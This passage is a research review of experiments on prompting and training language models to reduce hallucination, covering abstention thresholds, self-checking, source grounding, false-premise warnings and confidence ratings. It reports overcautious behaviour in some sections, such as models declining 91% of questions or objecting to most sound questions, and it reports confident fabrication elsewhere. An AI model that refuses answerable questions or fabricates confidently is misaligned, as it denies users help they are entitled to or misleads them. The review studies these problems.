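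The basic prompt, which used Kalai and colleagues' wording, instructed the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below the threshold and stated the credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91%.

With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share of declined questions by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the share fell by 5.5 points, even though the prompt required more certainty. When the prompt gave no threshold, adding the line raised the share from 4% to 54%.

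Four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold increased that by at most 3.4 points. Lack of room to decline more doesn't explain such small increases, though it might for the models that already declined 93% of questions at the 50% threshold.

Moon also tried other wordings at the 75% threshold:

| Wording of the prompt | Share of questions declined |
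|---|---|
| Basic rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain (no points mentioned) | 10% |
| Basic rule | 20% |
| A wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| A wrong answer earns 0 points and "I don't know" earns 0.75 | 35% |
| No threshold: say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer | 55% |
| Basic rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

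All but one of the rows set the same 75% certainty threshold, yet the rates of declining range from 9% to 91%. The exception, which permits the model to decline without giving a threshold, led to more declining than any version of the rule without the "I abstain" line. The four wordings with the highest rates all give the model the exact words to decline with.

The "I abstain" line both supplies a phrase and restricts the reply to that phrase or an answer. The experiment can't fully separate these effects, but asking for a short reply lowered the rate and offering "I don't know" raised it, which suggests that the phrase matters more than the restriction.

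The models differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Under the basic rule, the released version of OLMo 3 declined 70% of questions and that of Tulu 3 declined 4%. The models were also inconsistent from one threshold to the next. If a model has a fixed estimate of its chance of being right, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Under the basic rule, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did it on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself shift a model's estimate, so a reversal isn't necessarily a failure to follow the rule.

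### Supplying the probability

The models may have been able to apply the threshold but unable to estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. To test this, Moon showed models their own answers to 50 questions. Each prompt stated the chance that the answer was correct, gave a threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%.

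The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The score rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of showing a real question and answer. Some models seem to have mixed the supplied probability with their own assessment of the answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave the two roughly equal weight, so their results don't measure only whether they can apply a threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability and still hardly responded to the threshold.

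Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a shorter version of this test. But when they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them decline only about 3 points more often. Even a model that can compare two numbers it is given may not do so when it has to estimate one of them itself.

### A threshold applied from outside

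If a model doesn't apply the threshold, a program can. Moon had each model give its best answer, then asked it in a fresh chat whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". The raw probabilities were unreliable, so Moon rescaled them using questions with known answers. The program then showed an answer only if its rescaled probability was above the threshold.

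The program did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. When Moon rescaled the probabilities on the same kinds of questions as in the test, it answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Of those answers, 71%, 82% and 89% were correct. Models that received the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The program scored clearly higher than these models at 50%, probably because it answered more questions rather than because it chose them better. At 75%, Moon found no clear difference in score.

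The method failed when the questions changed. Moon rescaled the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied the same rescaling to PopQA with a threshold of 75%. The program answered 29% of the questions, scored lower than the "I abstain" line and would have done better by declining every question. With the rescaling done on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program declined too many questions. PopQA covers more obscure facts, so an answer with the same probability of "True" was presumably less likely to be right there. Someone who builds such a filter needs labeled questions similar to the ones users will ask, and most chatbot users can't see the underlying probabilities.

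These results all come from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answering short factual questions. They show how such models can fail to follow a threshold, but not how often the largest commercial models fail to follow one.

### Why the results differ

In two of these studies, how a prompt offered the option to decline mattered more than the stakes it stated. Permission to say "I don't know" cut GPT-5 mini's coverage by more than two-thirds, while a hundredfold increase in the penalty barely changed its false-answer rate. In Moon's experiment, one line added 71 points to the share of declined questions, and the threshold added none. GPT-5 mini did respond to a larger reward for declining, which appears to conflict with Moon's result because the threshold is also the reward in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards declining at all matters more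 than the size of the reward.

The RiskEval result fits less well. Its prompt supplied the word "ABSTAIN", and one version told the models when to use it, yet they kept answering. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included GPT-5-mini. It declined 71% of PopQA questions when the prompt simply allowed it to. On Humanity's Last Exam, its average score of −0.54 under high penalties means it answered at least 54% of the questions incorrectly.

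The prompts differed in ways that could matter. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* gave no reward for declining and told the model to "provide your best answer", which conflicts with the option to decline. It also asked for a confidence level, a request that more than doubled GPT-5 mini's coverage in I-CALM. The questions also differed, and a model may notice that it knows nothing about an obscure novelist more easily than it notices a mistake in a long calculation. None of these experiments changed the prompt and the type of question separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

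Size or training probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Kalai and colleagues and Moon worded the threshold identically and tested it on short, SimpleQA-type factual questions. The frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested generally declined more often as the threshold rose from 75% to 90%, but none of Moon's four released small models showed a detectable increase. Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek responded to a threshold, though neither followed it exactly.

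Giving the model a clear phrase for declining therefore probably works better than giving it a carefully chosen percentage, though the phrase can make some models decline far too often.

### Training models to obey the number

Developers could make stated thresholds more useful by training models to follow them. Moon tried this with OLMo 3, using thresholds of 50% and 90% during training. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected this. In a single run, the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question disrupted this behavior, and the model answered 93%.

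*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported more success and explained why an earlier attempt by other researchers had failed. Both attempts used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost more points the higher the threshold was.

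The earlier attempt used a common method that subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. That division can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a model declines four times and answers wrongly four times. At a threshold of 50%, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The method therefore gives declining a value of +1 and answering a value of −1. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer scores −9, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The values are again +1 and −1, so the model is trained the same way at both thresholds.

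This happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, as most mixed groups did. He and colleagues removed the division, but the large penalties at high thresholds then dominated training and made it unstable. They therefore scaled down both rewards and penalties at high thresholds, lightly at first and more strongly as training went on. Scaling both by the same factor leaves the best decision unchanged.

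They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with thresholds of up to 90%. Across eight tests, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still about 9 points short of the 90% that the highest threshold called for. Models trained by the earlier method hardly changed as the threshold rose.

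On problems from a mathematics competition, the model responded even to small changes in the threshold, and raising it from a low level removed many wrong answers and very few right ones. The obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified were much harder, and a larger 30-billion-parameter version got only 8% right when it had to answer every question. Across all thresholds, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 points, about the same as for a model without this training. It scored better overall than that model because it declined more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more accurate.

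Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with a similar approach. They trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. The untrained model, given only a prompt that stated the threshold, answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. The best trained version was much more cautious, answering 28% of the questions and getting 22% of those wrong.

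Little of that caution came from the threshold in the prompt. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2 points, and by about as much in a version trained with a fixed penalty. Making the penalty depend on the threshold improved the average score, but results varied too much between training runs to establish a benefit.

The two October studies may be compatible. Terven and colleagues had also removed the division, but they applied the full reduction in points at high thresholds from the start. When He and colleagues tried that, their model also failed to tell the thresholds apart. However, Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, so the amount of training could instead explain their model's failure.

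Their clearer gain came from training a second copy of the model to judge the answers of the first, which they left unchanged. On TriviaQA, a filter based on the original model's judgment of its own answers showed 20% of them, of which 23% were wrong. The trained judge showed 31%, of which 14.5% were wrong. On NQ-Open, which the judge had not trained on, the judge scored slightly below zero, so declining every question would have been better. Part of the shortfall arose because the automatic grader had marked some right answers as wrong, but the score was still just below zero after a partial human review.

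## Experiments with instructions to reason, self-check, use sources or doubt the question

Telling a model it may decline to answer mostly changes how many questions it answers. Users also give instructions meant to improve the answers themselves, such as "think step by step", "check your work", "use only this document" or "the question may contain mistakes". These instructions often come with extra computation or supplied text, and most experiments on them don't hold both constant, so they can't isolate the effect of the wording.

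### Reasoning step by step

A typical instruction is "Work through this one step at a time, then give your final answer on a separate line." It can help because a model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408, instead of producing 408 at once. The steps help with calculations and with questions that combine several facts, but they can't supply a missing fact.

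Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tested prompts of this kind on GPT-4, LLaMA 2, DeepSeek and other models. They report that it significantly reduced hallucinations in cases that were sensitive to the prompt, while other errors persisted. They measure that sensitivity for each model as follows:

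prompt sensitivity = average over prompts of |hallucination rate with that prompt − the model's average rate|

For example, a model that hallucinates on 20%, 30% and 40% of questions under three prompts has an average rate of 30%. The gaps from that average are 10, 0 and 10 points, so its prompt sensitivity, the average gap, is about 6.7 points. The same calculation across models, with the prompt held fixed, gives model variability. The median was 7.9 points for prompt sensitivity and 5.7 points for model variability.

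In this study, sensitivity counts as high when it is above the median. About half of any group of models will therefore count as highly sensitive, even if the prompt makes little difference to any of them. Sensitivity also rises as much when a prompt causes errors as when it prevents them.

Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so telling them to do so may add little. Their record on hallucination is mixed. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models programming requests that were impossible to satisfy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, fabricated code for 68% of them, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. The two models differ in other ways, including Qwen's specialization in code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

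The model with the lowest rate, MiniMax-M3 at 23%, was also a reasoning model. But on 28 of 361 requests it used its full limit of 16,384 tokens on reasoning and never answered. Eight of these were ordinary requests that it could have satisfied. With the limit raised to 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28 but still didn't answer the other five.

Long reasoning is not a sign of a reliable answer either. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 turn written requirements into class diagrams, which show the parts of a program and how they relate. They annotated 60 of its reasoning traces by hand and found no significant relationship between the length of a trace and the number of hallucinations. The most common problem was a diagram that didn't match the reasoning, which a user who checked only the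 reasoning would miss.

### Drafting, then checking the draft

In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed a procedure called chain-of-verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions separately, and revises the draft. If the draft says a novelist was born in Leeds, one of the questions would be "Where was she born?" The model answers it without seeing the draft, because otherwise it might copy its earlier claim.

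A chatbot user might write, "Draft an answer, list the facts it depends on as questions, answer each one afresh, and correct the draft where the new answers disagree with it." In a single conversation, the model can still see the draft while it answers the questions, so asking them in a new chat makes the check more independent. Even then, the same model does the checking, so it can catch an occasional error but is likely to repeat one that it makes consistently.

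Recent tests of self-checking without outside information have found small gains or none. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* describes a test of GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 on managing abnormal cervical screening results. In an exploratory part of the study, each model reviewed its responses against a checklist. The review corrected unsafe major errors in 3 of Gemini's 36 responses and 6 of DeepSeek's 36, and made no safe response unsafe. GPT-5.3 had made no such errors to correct.

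These counts are too small for a significance test, and the study reports none. They also understate how well the review worked on faulty responses, because the 36 include responses that needed no correction. A checklist differs from a plain "check your work" instruction because whoever writes it decides what the model should look for.

Rahmanian and colleagues compared preventing errors in diagrams with checking for them afterwards. They turned their list of common hallucinations into rules and added some of them to the prompt requesting a diagram. On 13 test cases with three Qwen3-based models, this raised the average F1 score by 4.0 percentage points. F1 combines the share of the diagram's elements that are correct with the share of the required elements that it includes. Also reviewing the finished diagram code gave no consistent extra benefit.

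The researchers had developed the rules on other exercises with a different model, not by tuning the prompt on the test cases, which makes the gain more credible. But there were only 13 cases, so a 52-point improvement by each of the three models on a single diagram would account for the whole gain.

Some gains from checking come from extra computation, as when Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice. A fair test of a self-checking prompt would therefore compare it with another use of the same amount of computation, such as asking the question several times without that prompt and taking the most common answer.

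Checking outside sources gives a model information it didn't have. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for a hospital bedside system, cites MedROAD V2, a medical system whose developers made it verify its clinical content by web search. Its hallucination rate fell from roughly 10% to roughly 3%, and its responses took three to five times as long. Typing "verify this" into a chatbot that can't search the web wouldn't have the same effect.

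### Keeping to a source

The prompt "Answer according to the national guideline" names a source but doesn't supply its text, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The user could instead paste in the guideline and add, "Answer only from the guideline below, quote the sentence that supports each claim, and say so if it doesn't cover the question." The user can then check the quotations by searching for them in the document.

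Supplying text seems to help. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 read reports of brain tumor operations and assigned the matching procedure codes. Supplying context significantly reduced hallucinations, and detailed general rules appeared to help more than example sentences. About half of the model's errors were codes that don't exist, and the rest were real codes that it misused. Looking up a code immediately reveals the first kind of error, but a misused real code can easily end up in the patient's record.

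In the cervical screening study, all three models performed better with a package of prompts directing them to the clinical guideline. The absolute gains were larger for the models that started out weaker, but this difference was not statistically significant. Because the prompts were tested as a package, the result doesn't show which part helped.

To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the document, a researcher needs four versions of each question: the question alone, with the instruction, with the document, and with both. If the document works as well alone as with the instruction, the instruction has added nothing. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions would attribute the document's contribution to the instruction.

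A program can also enforce the restriction. In the bedside system, the prompt contains all the numbers the model's summary should mention, with an instruction to add nothing else. A filter then rejects any summary with a number it can't trace to the prompt. This stops invented numbers but not misinterpretations of real ones, such as describing a falling heart rate as rising.

Asking a model for references is a much weaker safeguard than supplying it with sources. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of medical text from ChatGPT, in which 47% of the references were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and only 7% were both real and accurate. Newer models may do better, particularly if they can search the web, but readers still can't rely on a reference without opening it.

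### Warning that the question may contain errors

A question can contain a mistake, and a model may build on it instead of correcting it. A prompt to reduce this might be "Some details below may be wrong or invented. Point out any that you don't recognize before answering, and don't build on them."

The best-known test is by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Communications Medicine, August 2025). They wrote 300 brief simulated patient cases, which physicians validated. Each contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content.

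The researchers ran the cases on six models under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. One condition used the standard settings. Another added a mitigation prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. The third set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to 0, so that it picked the most likely word. The researchers counted an output as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

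The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5, as Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, report:

| Model | Hallucination rate without the mitigation prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six original models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in the later test | 65% | 7.67% |

The cautionary instruction cut the average hallucination rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half. Temperature made no significant difference, which makes sense if the most likely response to a case that mentions "serum neurostatin" is to discuss it. Short versions of the cases led to slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

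GPT-5 was misled more easily than GPT-4o without the caution, but much less easily with it. It evidently could treat an unfamiliar term as suspect but usually didn't unless told to. Mass General Brigham's announcement *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a similar pattern, in which models complied with illogical medical requests although they had the knowledge to challenge them. A warning can help in such cases because the model already has what it needs to object.

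Every case in the original experiment contained an invented detail, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often the cautionary instruction would make a model doubt a real test or symptom.

All of these models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and has since replaced both as its leading model. Studies published in 2026 found the same weakness in later tests, but they don't repeat this experiment on the newest models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that, in a study of nine models and more than a million prompts, the models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that they were especially likely to do so when the claim was in authoritative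 clinical prose.

The closest 2026 test of a warning is an experiment described by Nordqvist (2026) in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, in which 20 models received clinical instructions, some of them unsafe, and chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Short reminders to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because the models were following harmful instructions, not stating false facts.

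That experiment produced more than 10 million outputs from only 601 cases. Of those cases, 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a hospital database. Running the same case many times shows how consistent a model is, but gives little evidence of how it handles cases unlike these. In matched groups of ten runs, the models gave the same type of response every time in 80.4% of groups. In the rest, the type of response changed between runs, sometimes between safe and potentially harmful.

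The definition of a hallucination also affects how well a warning appears to work. In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which contained something invented, without using a mitigation prompt. Of the 500 responses, 89.8% contained some hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the difference came from citations that the researchers couldn't verify.

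For several categories, their scoring rule counted a response to an invented item as a hallucination only if it was at least 500 characters long and contained no phrases from a list of hedges. Under such a rule, a mitigation prompt could improve a model's score just by making the model add "this may not be well established" to its description of a treatment that doesn't exist.

### Objections to sound questions

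A test of a prompt that warns about false assumptions also needs questions without them. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, with 120 questions that rested on a false assumption and 120 that didn't. The standard prompt only asked for an answer. The other told the model that if the question contained a false assumption, it should "briefly point out what is wrong with it instead of answering".

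The model objected to none of the false assumptions with the standard prompt and to 74% of them with the warning, but the warning also led it to object to 57% of the sound questions. This produced new hallucinations, such as the statement in one mistaken objection that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, objecting to 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of the sound ones.

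These error rates matter more in ordinary use, where most questions are probably sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions rest on a false assumption. At Llama's rates, the model would object to 37 of those 50 and to about 542 of the other 950, so a user would see about 15 mistaken objections for every justified one. Even the justified objections might not help, since the model can notice a false assumption and then correct it wrongly.

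The researchers got better results when they used a separate classifier to choose which questions got the warning. They trained it on other questions from the same collection and had it select 35% of the test questions for the warning prompt. Qwen then objected to 41% of the false assumptions and 16% of the sound questions. Selecting 35% at random would have produced objections to about 27% of each, so the classifier distinguished false assumptions from sound questions, which the wording alone had not done.

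Both models are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may tell false assumptions from true ones much better. Still, the result shows something the vignette experiment could not have detected. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary question answering, which gets worse when a model checks assumptions poorly.

### Requests for software that does not exist

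The benchmark that Dasu and colleagues published in September 2026 did include sound requests. It has 91 programming requests that can be satisfied and 270 similar ones that can't. Some of the impossible requests contradict a mathematical result. Others name a package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry) that doesn't exist. The only grounded response to an impossible request is to point out the problem, perhaps while offering a real alternative.

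Across 17 models, 54% of the responses to impossible requests were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The rest were grounded answers, such as corrections of a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 sound requests. The experiment didn't include a mitigation prompt, so it doesn't show whether a warning would have helped the models catch more impossible requests or led them to object to more sound ones.

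Larger models did better on mathematical impossibilities, where the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. Size helped less with plausible inventions, and the largest models still made up details for 85% of the requests naming invented packages for the programming languages JavaScript or Rust. DeepSeek-V3.2, the biggest model tested, invented installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip for a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". Such answers are also a security risk, because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package.

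A model can deduce from general principles that some algorithms are impossible, but whether anyone has published a package under a certain name is an arbitrary fact, which can be settled by checking the registry. A warning might make the model question more package names, but it doesn't show which ones exist.

The researchers also varied how each request began. These are six of the ten versions, with hallucination rates averaged over all models:

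| How the request was presented | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Part of modernizing a service | 63% |
| Something a tech lead asked for | 56% |
| Work on a deadline | 52% |
| A quick, casual question | 44% |
| A question from someone learning the language | 43% |

Requests that sounded like routine, approved work produced about 21 points more hallucination than questions did, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) similarly found that routine task requests suppress factual correction. One of its test requests is to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, although GPT-4 came out in 2023. A user could therefore try asking "Does this package exist?" before asking for code that uses it. Dasu and colleagues suggest that coding tools do something similar, but didn't test it.

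A weakness of the comparison is that each request appeared in only one version. The 23 documentation requests were different from the 32 learner requests and may have been harder to see through. The order of the versions stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the result, but it still could. Running every request in all ten versions would settle whether it does.

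Dasu and colleagues also found that which prompt a model received explained 34% of the variance in hallucination outcomes, compared with 15% for which model it was. The prompts asked for different things, such as an invented package in one case and an impossible algorithm in another, so the 34% mostly reflects what people ask for. It doesn't show that wording matters more than the choice of model, because it is only weak evidence about the effect of rewording a single request.

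Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses, with a note explaining why each request was impossible. Its grades agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses. One of the researchers labeled the sample without seeing the model's grades, but re-examined every disagreement before the final comparison, which may have raised the agreement. Agreement was only 67% on how a model had hallucinated, for instance confidently or with a caveat. The main result doesn't depend on that distinction, but it does affect the finding that about two-thirds of the hallucinations came without a caveat.

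### Short answers and bare commands

A request for a short answer could increase hallucination by leaving no room for a correction. In Dasu and colleagues' experiment, the median refusal was 2,953 characters long and the median confident fabrication was 2,239, so explaining a problem took more space than ignoring it. However, their casual question, in which they told the model that a short snippet was fine, had one of the lowest hallucination rates. Phrasing the prompt as a question may have offset any harm from asking for brevity.

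In Moon's experiment, which gives more direct evidence, asking small models to reply in a few words made them decline to answer less than half as often. A user who wants a short answer might therefore do well to add "or say that you don't know", though the model may then refuse too often.

None of these experiments tested "Do not hallucinate" on its own, so its effect remains unknown. Like "Be accurate", it gives the model neither facts nor a method. It might still make a model more cautious, as the general principles in the I-CALM prompt did, but those came with a scoring scheme and permission to decline. The one-line caution in the medical experiment is more specific because it tells the model that the question may contain an error.

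### Reviews that give each method one percentage

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies published up to April 2025. It reports that hallucinations fell by 30–50% when models were given retrieved text, by 20–35% with self-reflection, and by 85–95% in systems where human experts oversaw the output. The methods cannot be reliably ranked from these figures, because the studies' designs, outcomes and measures differed too much for Basu and Huynh to pool the results in a meta-analysis.

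The absolute change behind a percentage reduction also depends on the starting rate. A 30% cut could take a hallucination rate from 10% to 7% or from 60% to 42%. The studies didn't test the methods on the same questions or models, so the ranges can't show that retrieval works better than self-reflection. Seven of the 44 studies were themselves reviews, so some experiments may count more than once. Basu and Huynh rated 11 of the studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low.

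One of the ranges measures improved detection of hallucinations, not a reduction in them. The paper's table lists red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, with a 20–40% reduction in hallucinations, while its abstract describes the same figure as an improvement in detecting them. Finding more errors is useful, but the model makes just as many until someone fixes the cause.

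Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also compare methods by effectiveness and cost. They kept 30 articles and excluded 58 because they couldn't get the full text. Their tables often use a single study to represent a technique, so a figure may be one experiment's result on one set of questions. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a more cautious review, covers 21 sources. Only five were empirical studies, and they differed so much in models, settings and definitions of hallucination that the reviewers did not combine the results.

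## Experiments that ask the model how sure it is

A user can ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer ("How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?") instead of letting it decline to answer. If the ratings were reliable, she could check only the answers with low ratings. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* points out that the request works with any chatbot and adds little text. But chatbots tend to give high ratings to right and wrong answers alike. Researchers have tried to correct this by asking differently, rescaling the ratings afterwards and intervening inside the model.

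### Five ways to ask

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Method | Request to the model | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Answer and give your confidence from 0 to 100% | "Canberra, 90%" |
| Word scale | Answer and pick a phrase from a list | "Canberra, highly likely", which the researcher counts as 90% |
| Several candidates | Give several answers, each with a probability | "Canberra 70%, Sydney 25%, Melbourne 5%" |
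| Repeated sampling | Answer the same question many times | 16 of 20 answers are "Canberra", so confidence is 80% |
| Separate question | Judge whether a proposed answer is true | The model gives "True" a probability of 85% |

Verbalized confidence can be a percentage, a phrase or a list of candidates. Repeated sampling measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that answers "Sydney" every time gets 100%. For the true-or-false question, researchers usually read the probability the model assigns to "True", as Moon did. Chatbot users can instead ask for a percentage in a separate message after the answer.

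### A lower rating or a better ranking

A prompt can bring the average rating closer to the model's accuracy, or it can separate right answers from wrong ones. It may do one without the other. Suppose a model gives four answers:

| Answer | Original rating | Every rating lowered by 35 points | Ratings reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| B (right) | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| C (wrong) | 90% | 55% | 85% |
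| D (wrong) | 80% | 45% | 80% |
| Average | 87.5% | 52.5% | 87.5% |

Only half of the answers are right, so the original ratings are far too high and the lowered ones are about right on average. But a user with time to check two answers would pick B and D with either set of ratings and miss the error in C. With the reordered ratings, she would pick C and D and catch both errors, although the model is as overconfident as before.

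A common ranking score pairs every right answer with every wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating. Here it is 0.75 for both the original and the lowered ratings, and 1 for the reordered ones. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average.

### Listing alternatives

The best-known prompting remedies come from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science exam questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. They asked the models for two or four candidate answers, each with a probability, because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. The candidate with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

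These are ChatGPT's results on 1,000 science questions:

| Method | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking measure (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten repeated answers | 0.256 | 0.752 |
| Separate question on whether the answer is true | 0.312 | 0.677 |
| One answer with a percentage | 0.234 | 0.744 |
| Two candidates | 0.132 | 0.766 |
| Four candidates | 0.065 | 0.763 |

The ranking measure in this table is the average accuracy as the model answers more of the questions, starting with those it is surest about. Asking for four candidate answers cut ChatGPT's calibration error by nearly three-quarters compared with asking for a single percentage, but the ranking measure hardly changed. The prompt made ChatGPT less overconfident without making it much better at identifying its mistakes. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on these questions, with its calibration error falling from 0.201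 to 0.056 and its ranking measure from 0.843 to 0.815. Telling the models to reason step by step before rating their answers did not improve calibration.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) tested a wider set of remedies, including combining the confidence ratings from several responses. No technique was consistently best, and all of them performed poorly on questions that required professional knowledge.

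### Questions about medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, April 2026) also used questions that are difficult because they require professional knowledge. It tested eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on 2,012 questions about X-rays and other medical scans. The questions came from three collections (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019). A third were yes/no questions, and the rest were open, such as which organ looks abnormal.

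All eight models were overconfident, and the larger ones were not reliably better calibrated. Qwen3-VL-32B got 65% of the questions right, but its average confidence, measured by repeated sampling, was 95%.

The next table shows the calibration error averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (0.42 means 42 points). The last column shows how many tokens the models had to produce for each open question.

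| Method | Error, yes/no questions | Error, open questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 repeated answers | 0.18 | 0.29 | 144 |
| 20 repeated answers, each with reasoning | 0.20 | 0.29 | 2,890 |
| Percentage | 0.24 | 0.42 | 40 |
| Percentage after reasoning | 0.27 | 0.40 | 141 |
| Percentage, with a threat of punishment for confident errors | 0.24 | 0.43 | 44 |
| Three candidates | 0.29 | 0.36 | 92 |
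| Word scale | 0.38 | 0.40 | 28 |
| Percentage in a separate message | 0.25 | 0.79 | 168 |

Repeated sampling had the lowest error but required more than three times as much text as asking for a plain percentage. Adding reasoning to each sample multiplied the amount of text by 20 and gained almost nothing. Threatening the model with punishment didn't help either, which fits the finding that penalties didn't affect whether other models answered.

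Asking the model to list three candidate answers was the only rewording that clearly helped with open questions. It lowered the error on those questions for six of the eight models, but it raised the error on yes/no questions for six. A yes/no question has only two answers, which may be why asking for three made things worse there.

The effect on ranking varied too. For InternVL3-8B on open questions, listing candidates cut the error from 0.35 to 0.15 and raised the ranking score from 0.61 to 0.74. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it worsened both measures. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the error fell from 0.55 to 0.29, while the ranking score stayed at about 0.62.

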